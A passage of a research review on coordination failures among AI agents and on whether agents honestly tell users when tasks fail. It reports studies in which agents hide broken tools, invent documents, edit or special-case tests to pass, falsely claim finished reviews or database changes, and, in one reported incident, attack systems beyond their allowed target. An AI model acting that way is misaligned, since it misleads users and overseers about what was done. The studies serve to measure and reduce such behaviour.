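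In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents with a single agent that had to add both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of the same models working alone. An inability to program the features therefore doesn't explain many of the pairs' failures.

This comparison favours the single agent, though, because it could read both feature descriptions. Each agent in a pair saw only its own and depended on its partner to explain the other. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra work of exchanging information that the single agent already had.

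In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) scored coordination separately from other abilities. They put teams of agents into ALEM, a survival game with mining, building, trading and combat. Some of its tasks require agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time.

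The table shows scores in the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward. The total is not the sum of the other two columns because the researchers calculated each percentage separately.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score of the 13 models on ordinary tasks, but smaller models beat it on coordination. Its agents traded with each other more often than Gemini's (48.9 times against 29.3) but revived fallen teammates about half as often (3.4 against 6.9). An agent can evidently play the game well, and even take many cooperative actions, without coordinating well.

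The Gemini team's result also makes Cemri and colleagues' conjecture look less certain. With no training in the game, the team coordinated about as well as agents that other methods had trained for a billion steps, so a better model may remove some failures that look organisational. There was still room for improvement. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, earned 22.1% of the total reward after only 455 of the 10,000 available steps, though this score is a rough guide because they played just one session in this setting.

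Some of the apparent poor teamwork in ALEM comes from agents lacking information about when teamwork is necessary. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination when it had only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when Tessera and colleagues also gave it the coordination rules and marked which targets needed more than one agent.

The engineer could still reply that these agents are incompetent at coordinating, which seems fair and is compatible with calling the failures breaches of commitment. The useful distinction is between an agent that needs to do its own part of the work better and one that needs to tell its partners something.

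### Messages without effect

Many of the newer failures occur after an agent has spoken. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if this work didn't exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or the two never made a promise that the other could check. |
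| Communication | 26% | The agents did not share plans or progress effectively, or left questions unanswered. |

In an example of the first cause, agent A said that it would modify a file and call a function that agent B was writing. B told A where it would insert a related piece of code. Each had given the other the necessary information, but A proceeded as if B's code would not be there, and the merge failed. In an example of the third cause, one agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer. Both then continued on assumptions that might be incompatible.

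Cemri and colleagues attributed only 0.17% of failures to ignoring another agent's input, far below the 42% in CooperBench. The categories differ, since a CooperBench agent could acknowledge a message and still fail to work out what it meant for its own code. CooperBench agents also edit separate copies of the code at the same time, while agents in MetaGPT, one of Cemri and colleagues' systems, pass work from one to the next. The sample of 50 runs is also small, and the researchers sorted it by judgement.

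Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a coding agent can't see its partner's files, so it has to rely on what the partner says they contain. The researchers do not test this hypothesis.

Messages also fail to take effect in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer, on subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming. They found failures of recovery, in which the agents did not correct a mistake or make use of a correction, in 94.9% of these debates.

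That figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The more informative comparison is with 500 debates that ended correctly, where the annotation method identified errors without being given the outcome:

| Kind of error | Debates with a correct answer | Debates with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
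| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

Agents made individual errors about equally often in both groups, but in the debates that went wrong, they handled one another's answers differently. Most problems in the first round were errors of reasoning or framing. Premature agreement became more common in the second round, after agents had seen one another's answers.

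Across six sets of questions, a minority of agents with the right answer lost the argument in 13.5% of debates and changed the group's answer in only 5.8%. On the ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate, and correct minorities lost more often in the larger groups.

Joint intentions theory can describe what happened to these minorities but gives little reason to object to it. Under the theory, an agent that knows the group is wrong should keep trying to tell the others if its first attempt fails. But once the majority persuades it, the agent no longer believes what it was trying to report, so its commitment to reporting it ends. The group then mutually believes that it has found the answer, which is an orderly end to the task under the theory.

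Better evidence helped most. On two sets of questions that required several facts, letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them small, and did not study agents that write software or work mainly through files and tools, so their figures may not apply to systems like ChatDev.

### Whether communication helps

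Pairs in CooperBench spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. For most of the models, communication reduced merge conflicts, where two edits to the same lines cannot be combined automatically. But it made no statistically significant difference to whether the finished program passed its tests.

What the agents discussed seems to explain this. Of the runs in which an agent stated a plan in its first turn, 29.4% ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of the other runs. Runs without conflicts also contained more references to specific files and line numbers, which settle where each agent will work. In one run, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use, so the two halves did not work together.

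In ALEM, by contrast, Tessera and colleagues found that communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Its tasks may be better suited to short messages. Two agents that have to mine a rock together need to agree on which rock to mine and when, and they can see almost immediately whether the plan worked. Two programmers may have to agree on a whole design, and a misunderstanding can stay hidden until someone merges their code.

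The successful CooperBench pairs sometimes did what the older theory recommends without being told to. Some pairs divided the work and each agent confirmed the division, much like Smith and Cohen's request followed by a confirmation. Others agreed on exact line ranges, or one agent offered a choice between complete plans and the other picked one. Khatua and colleagues rarely found such exchanges, and they propose making them routine by having agents paste in the exact form of a function or agree on precise insertion points, so that a partner has something to check.

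On a selection of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is to be expected when more pieces of work have to fit together, so failed teamwork may not explain the whole drop.

The agents in these studies mostly worked within one system, under one developer's instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have separate principals and keep their working information private. It notes that three of Cemri and colleagues' modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) depend on a shared process and do not arise in such teams. These three modes, all plain errors, made up 22.8% of the failures in the earlier table.

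If the other modes stayed as common as before, breaches of teamwork would rise from about 29% to 37% of the total. Separate principals probably make some of those other modes more common too. In the same taxonomy, a lead agent's silence is a more severe form of failing to ask for clarification, because the agents no longer share information that might have made the question unnecessary.

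## Impossible tasks: whether agents tell the person who set them

The failures in the previous section occurred between agents. The person who set the task usually sees none of those exchanges and relies on the final response. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a file and find the recommended dose of a drug, but the file won't open. The agent can say so, or it can give a plausible number instead.

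### Whether agent and principal are a team

If the agent says nothing, the user is in much the same position as driver B when A has lost the way. The user waits for a result that isn't coming, or makes plans that depend on it. An invented number is worse, because the user stops waiting and acts on it. But joint intentions theory bases the commitment to report on a joint persistent goal, not on the harm that silence does, so it requires a report only if the user and the agent have such a goal.

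The user and the agent could share a joint persistent goal even if the user does nothing, because such a goal, unlike a joint intention, doesn't require the members to act together. The user could be committed to getting the dose from the file while leaving all the work to the agent.

A bigger obstacle is that the user and the agent may never have exchanged commitments. Smith and Cohen's account requires the agent to confirm the user's request, but many agents start work without doing so. Even if starting work counts as acceptance, as it did in the previous section's test for a breach, the theory also requires each side to believe that the other has the goal, and nobody can inspect a language model's goals directly.

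A joint persistent goal would bind the user too. If he found the dose elsewhere, he would be committed to telling the agent. Most users would probably stop the program or ignore its answer without feeling that they had let a teammate down. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the pair as a superior and a subordinate. It draws on research into organisations, where employees sometimes hide bad news from managers to protect their image or avoid punishment.

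Singh's social commitments suit this one-sided arrangement better, with the agent as debtor and the user as creditor. An observer couldn't see José learn that the bank was shut, but can check the log to see whether an error message reached the agent. It remains unclear whether an agent that commits to finding the dose has also committed to telling the user if it can't.

It seems reasonable to assume it has. Otherwise the arrangement would be as fragile as the bystander's offer to open a door, and of little use for long jobs. So there is reason to expect a report whether or not we call the pair a team. Joint intentions theory still helps work out when the report is due and what it has to achieve.

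### Broken tools, missing files and decoys

Guo and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, in fields such as medicine, economics and law. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-weight models. The instructions didn't encourage lying, and the researchers removed any wording that put explicit pressure on the agent or warned it against making things up.

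GPT-5 judged whether each final response disclosed the problem. The standard was lenient, since an agent that invented a document counted as honest if it gave any hint that the document was synthetic.

| Obstacle | Average concealment | Average disclosure | Lowest and highest concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file don't work. | 62.5% | 37.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5%; Kimi K2, 97.5% |
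| The file opens, but its contents are incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant. | 76.4% | 23.6% | Llama 3.1 405B, 55%; Kimi K2, 90% |
| The file won't open, but a decoy with a similar name will. | 53.6% | Not measured | Llama 3.1 405B, 2.5%; GLM-4.5, 90% |
| The agent must download a file and do a further task, but has no download tool. | 72.0% | 28.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30%; Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 97.5% |
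| The file that the agent must download doesn't exist. | 58.4% | 41.6% | GPT-5, 0%; DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 82.5% |

In the decoy tasks, an agent counts as concealing only if it hid the failure and answered from the decoy. An agent that hid the failure and guessed would not count, so the remaining 46.4% were not all honest. In the last row, the individual models' rates average 58.4%, although Guo and colleagues report 60.7%.

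In about 45% of the runs where the file didn't exist, the agents saved an invented document on the user's computer and hid that they had invented it. GPT-5 also invented documents but labelled them as synthetic, so its concealment rate on these tasks was zero. Guo and colleagues think this probably reflects OpenAI's specific work against deception. If so, the effect was narrow, because GPT-5 still concealed the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools and 75% of those with inadequate files.

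The wording of the request made a large difference. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which may leave no room to say that the file wouldn't open. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had concealed most, and separately tried telling the agents not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual promptly:

| Model | Concealment with fixed format | Without fixed format | Concealment without instruction to report | With instruction to report |
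|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

A user who insists on a bare answer is therefore partly responsible for getting one. But a quarter to a half of the responses hid the problem even when the user had explicitly asked to hear about it.

### Tests that contradict the specification

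Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered such tests so that no correct program could pass them. In one task, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3.

ImpossibleBench used 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench and 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, two established sets of coding tasks. Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed one expected value in the tests, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave the written specification priority over the tests. They told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed one. An agent could therefore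 pass only by violating the specification or changing the tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. In one case, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

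Prompts again made a large difference. The strict instructions cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. In the loosest prompt, the user asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. The agent couldn't do both, and the user hadn't said which mattered more.

On the software repairs, however, rates stayed high even under the strict instructions, perhaps partly because the agents had been told to stop but had no effective way to do so. The harness kept returning the failed tests and prompting another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let the agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention and ended the run at once. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

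This is good evidence that a way to report failure reduces cheating in some models. It doesn't show how often agents concealed what they had done, because the benchmark only counts passes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 disobeyed the instruction not to modify tests when it reversed one, but it left a comment in the file justifying the change, so a user who opened the file could have discovered it.

### Claims of success that the final state contradicts

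Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims in tasks that nobody had made impossible. In one example of what Advani calls "false success", an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no record of this.

His main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of these. They claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted that they couldn't finish or handed over to a person in 44%. The rest were ambiguous. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead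 of checking whether it had.

These figures probably include some honest mistakes and half-truths. Advani classified each failure by searching the agent's closing message for phrases that indicate completion or failure. An agent that correctly changed a flight but overlooked the customer's second request could truthfully write that the flight "has been changed" and still be counted in these figures.

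His second dataset, from AppWorld, avoids this problem. Some agents there record either success or failure in a database when they finish. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani examined. He left out runs with no verdict and agent designs that always recorded success. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o.

In tau2-bench, false success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the current state. This comparison relies on one telecom domain with only 15 false successes, and Advani doesn't claim that the customer's access caused the difference.

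Asking a second model to read the conversation did little to help detect false successes. Advani tried five models as judges, with various prompts, and none scored above 0.65 at telling these from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

### What the agent had noticed

A user who receives a false report can't tell whether the agent overlooked the problem, worked around it or hid it. Joint intentions theory treats these differently:

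| Behaviour | What happens to the request for a dose | Whether the reporting commitment applies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't notice that the task is impossible. | It misreads a damaged file and sincerely reports the wrong dose. | No, because it doesn't believe that the goal is impossible. |
| It notices and substitutes another task. | It takes a dose from a different file. | Yes. It meets the commitment if it tells the user about the change and breaks it otherwise. |
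| It notices and reports success. | It invents a dose and attributes it to the file. | Yes. It breaks the commitment and also gives the user a false belief. |

How to read the second row depends on what the user wanted. If he wanted the dose from any reliable source, the agent has changed only its method, and the shared goal still stands. A joint persistent goal alone wouldn't require a report, though Jennings's convention for failed recipes would. If he wanted the dose recommended in that particular file, the original goal is impossible, and the agent has replaced it with one he never set. The second reading is more natural for some of Guo and colleagues' decoy tasks, because the user had asked for a document marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL".

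The third row is the clearest failure but the hardest to describe within the theory. Smith and Cohen assume sincerity, which rules this case out. Under the theory, the agent never had a joint persistent goal, like the driver who gets bored and leaves.

None of the three studies fully separates these behaviours. Guo and colleagues define deception as a final report that makes the work look more successful than the log shows it was, which could include cases where the agent hadn't noticed the failure. They do find signs that agents noticed in the ten runs they describe in detail. One agent looking for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific number. But these runs are chosen examples, so they don't show how often agents noticed.

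In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 justified breaking a specification as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around simulated spaces, describes some that reported success after making no progress. It is also unclear whether these agents misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the run.

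The same study also found failures to report success, which the reporting commitment covers too. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 runs but didn't report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating what an agent notices. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values in fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. Some failures returned an error status. Others were marked "ok", but the value was missing, garbled, out of date or blacked out. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning, or if it gave no value and blamed a made-up policy or limit.

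None of the responses was dishonest under the main prompt when the tool returned an error status, but when it returned "ok", the rate of dishonesty reached 45.3% for blacked-out values. That figure may overstate the harm, because it counts agents that repeated "[REDACTED]" as the balance, which would have misled few users. Still, the difference suggests that many false answers begin when an agent does not recognize that a tool has failed.

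When asked, the model could usually tell whether the lookup had failed. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring it to declare the lookup "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and the overall rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The requirement may have prompted a check that the model would otherwise have skipped, so the drop doesn't prove that it had previously noticed the failures and hidden them.

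These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, whose agents often concealed failures even though many of the broken tools returned error messages. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Sethi and colleagues' agent needed one value and had one tool, so after an error it had little else to do. Guo and colleagues' agents could search the web, open other files or move on to a second task, and many had to fit their answer into a set format. An error message seems to help an agent notice a failure, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will report the failure in its final response after doing further work.

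### Later models

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models behave better in some of these situations. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, describes a test based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

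That result concerns the second behaviour more than the third, because an agent can stay within its limits and still claim to have finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety report, gives the rates at which two models cheated on impossible tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged. On tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

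Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But Mythos 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that asks it to assert something it knows to be false. A user who relies on an agent's report may therefore also be relying on a developer whose instructions the user has never seen.

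None of these figures measures how often a 2026 model would admit that it couldn't open a file. But newer models still give misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues found them from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even on tasks the agents could have completed.

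## Unfinished reviews and abandoned plans: what agents report

Many of the agents in the previous section faced tasks that someone had made impossible, but an agent can also leave a feasible job unfinished. Suppose a user asks an agent to check 240 mathematical proofs, and it stops after reading 74.

Joint intentions theory commits a team to its goal, not to every step that a member planned to take towards it. If the agent planned to read the proofs in order and then finds a better order, it can switch, though Jennings's convention would require it to mention the change. The theory is stricter if the user wanted the agent to read every proof. The agent can then skip the remaining proofs only if it believes that reading them is impossible or no longer matters, not because reading them is tedious.

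Whatever its reason for stopping, the agent should not leave the user believing it read all 240 proofs. A user who knows that some were not read can ask the agent to review the rest or find another reviewer.

### Five reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In each task, the agent has to examine a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files to check whether an incomplete review had missed something important.

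| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | Four, including stored payment-card numbers |
| Review the configuration of a computing infrastructure | 100 | One, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Decide whether payments software is ready for release | 221 | Four, including a function that checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
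| Vet mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | Three incorrect steps |
| Choose a software team's work for its next planning period | 519 | Three, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

All the tools worked, and each collection was small enough to fit in the context window of any of the eight proprietary models. The instructions put no pressure on the agents, and each agent was asked to state how it had scoped its review.

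A file counted as "touched" if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if the line came from a search. This rule is lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines, and the review still counted as complete because it had touched every file.

When an agent left files untouched, a language-model judge compared the list of touched files with the agent's final response and saved report. The judge determined whether the agent had disclosed the gap, said nothing about it, or falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading.

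### False claims and silence

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent did not touch every file, and 80.4% of these incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Said nothing about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
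| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
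| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false statements, but in two thirds of its incomplete reviews it didn't tell the user the review was incomplete. Counting both false statements and omissions, about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate because it disclosed more gaps than any other model, though it falsely claimed a full review in all the other cases.

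Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. An agent could also mislead without making a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but it did not say that it had left 85 of them unopened. A reader would probably assume that it had opened them all.

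An agent can leave work undone without misleading anyone. Claude Opus 5 told its user that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, said which folders they came from, and described 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its report. The user might still complain that it should have read them, but would know what remained to be done.

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Those that skipped files missed 42.0% when they said nothing about it and 58.2% when they falsely claimed a full review.

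The unread files explain much of the difference in missed defects, because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the extra misses, since agents that admitted the gap missed even more (76.8%). Many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. A false claim does harm because it gives the user no reason to check the work again.

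An agent could read a file without checking it properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof.

These rates do not describe agents' work in general. All five tasks are file reviews, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

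The judge was another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or merely said nothing, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reviews. The judge was therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

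### Reports that pass through an orchestrator

An orchestrator with several subagents can cover more files, but it depends on their reports to know what they covered. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They told the agents to use subagents in half the runs and to work alone in the other half. The review counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

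| Result | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a false claim | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete reviews that said nothing about the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

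Delegation helped agents find more defects and reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183. But when a gap remained, agents almost never told the user. The Claude models accounted for most of the drop in admissions, from 56 when working alone to 10 when delegating. The GPT models had admitted only 10 gaps even when working alone.

The orchestrator may not have known about some of these gaps. Suppose it gives a subagent 50 files, and the subagent skips five but reports that it has finished. The combined log shows the gap, but the orchestrator normally sees only the subagent's final message. If the orchestrator believes that message and tells the user the review is complete, it passes on a false belief without breaking its own reporting commitment, and the subagent is at fault.

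Alternatively, a subagent may have reported the gap but the orchestrator left it out, or the orchestrator may never have assigned the files to anyone. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases, because the judge saw only what reached the user. Distinguishing them would require comparing each subagent's final message with its part of the log.

The higher misleading rate also doesn't prove that delegation made the agents less honest. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, up from 86.9%, so the remaining gaps were probably smaller and easier to overlook.

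An orchestrator can check some of what its subagents report. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 had a subagent examine several groups of files and then verified the subagent's main findings, including the disabled fraud alarm, before reporting them. This protects the user against false findings, but it would not have revealed a file that the subagent had skipped, since a skipped file produces no finding to verify.

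### Plans that agents abandon

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final response.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is approximate because a language model extracted many of the steps from the agents' prose, and in a hand-checked sample about one in five of the extracted steps was not in the text.

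Dropping steps did not seem to make the work worse, since how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code. This would make sense if agents often have good reasons to change their plans, such as discovering that the error is in a different file from the one they planned to edit.

A gap between plan and action is weak evidence of deception. SPADE-Bench, a test published by Bu, Li and colleagues in 2026, uses such gaps to look for strategic deception. According to Smyth and colleagues, it puts agents under pressure and simulates their tools, so its results may not carry over to ordinary work. Under joint intentions theory, the test would also need to establish what the user still believed about the missing step.

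The final responses mentioned only about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical response made four claims. But a developer rarely needs to know about every file the agent opened. The reporting commitment concerns the status of the goal, which a short response can state accurately.

### Whether reports follow the plan or the work

It matters more if a report describes the planned work instead of the actual work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this with a "repair index". They sorted every planned, executed and reported step into one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated what share of the report's steps also appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

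```
C(R, X)  =  (most steps of R that appear in X in the same order) / (steps in R)

Repair   =  C(report, plan) − C(report, log)
```

Other steps may come in between. The index is positive if the report fits the plan better and negative if it fits the log better.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the program and run the tests. It actually reads the settings, edits the program, reads an error message and edits the program again. It never runs the tests. Three possible reports would score as follows:

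| Report | Match with plan | Match with log | Repair index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I edited the program and ran the tests." | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +0.50 |
| "I read the settings and edited the program." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| "I edited the program, read an error message and edited the program again." | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | −0.33 |

The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Its median was negative when agents followed their plans exactly and positive in the sessions that departed most.

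Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the index can't be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the highest possible score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the lengths of the plan, log and report did not explain the correlation, but that finding doesn't remove the formula's limit on the score.

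A positive score still means that the report's steps did not all match the log in order. It doesn't prove that the agent made a false claim, because a report that describes real work in a different order could also score above zero.

### Counting false claims in real reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims directly. They used matching rules and a language model to check each claim against the log, and classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model accepted 66 of the claims, but the human coder accepted only 36. Agreement was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.185), so they report the 35.3% but draw no conclusions from it.

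Two of the claims judged by hand show what such a measure should detect. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained no command that would have created one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) obtained a more reliable figure from the same collection. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the agents' records, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

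Their definition is broader than overclaiming because it includes sincere mistakes about what the work achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The agent may well have believed that it had finished, which makes its report easier to excuse than a claim that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

Yang and colleagues also studied claims that developers had challenged and agents had then withdrawn. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the agent had accomplished. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

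These challenged claims came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a larger study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second collection. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work.

This is a share of complaints, not sessions, and a developer who believed a false report would have had no reason to complain. Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but the share about misreporting grew. When Tang and colleagues analysed agents built into code editors and command-line agents separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents than about editor agents, and sessions with command-line agents became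 more common later in the period, so the change in tools may explain part of the trend.

All three studies draw on SWE-chat, so they are not independent confirmations. Most SWE-chat sessions used a single product, Claude Code.

### Other tasks and developers' own tests

Agents make false claims of completion in coding tasks as well as file reviews. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, agents reported 52% of the failed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. They reported 73% of the successful steps the same way, so a claim of completion was fairly weak evidence that a step had succeeded.

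Agents' admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, none of the 21 final reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. All nine unsupported reports claimed success, though these numbers are small.

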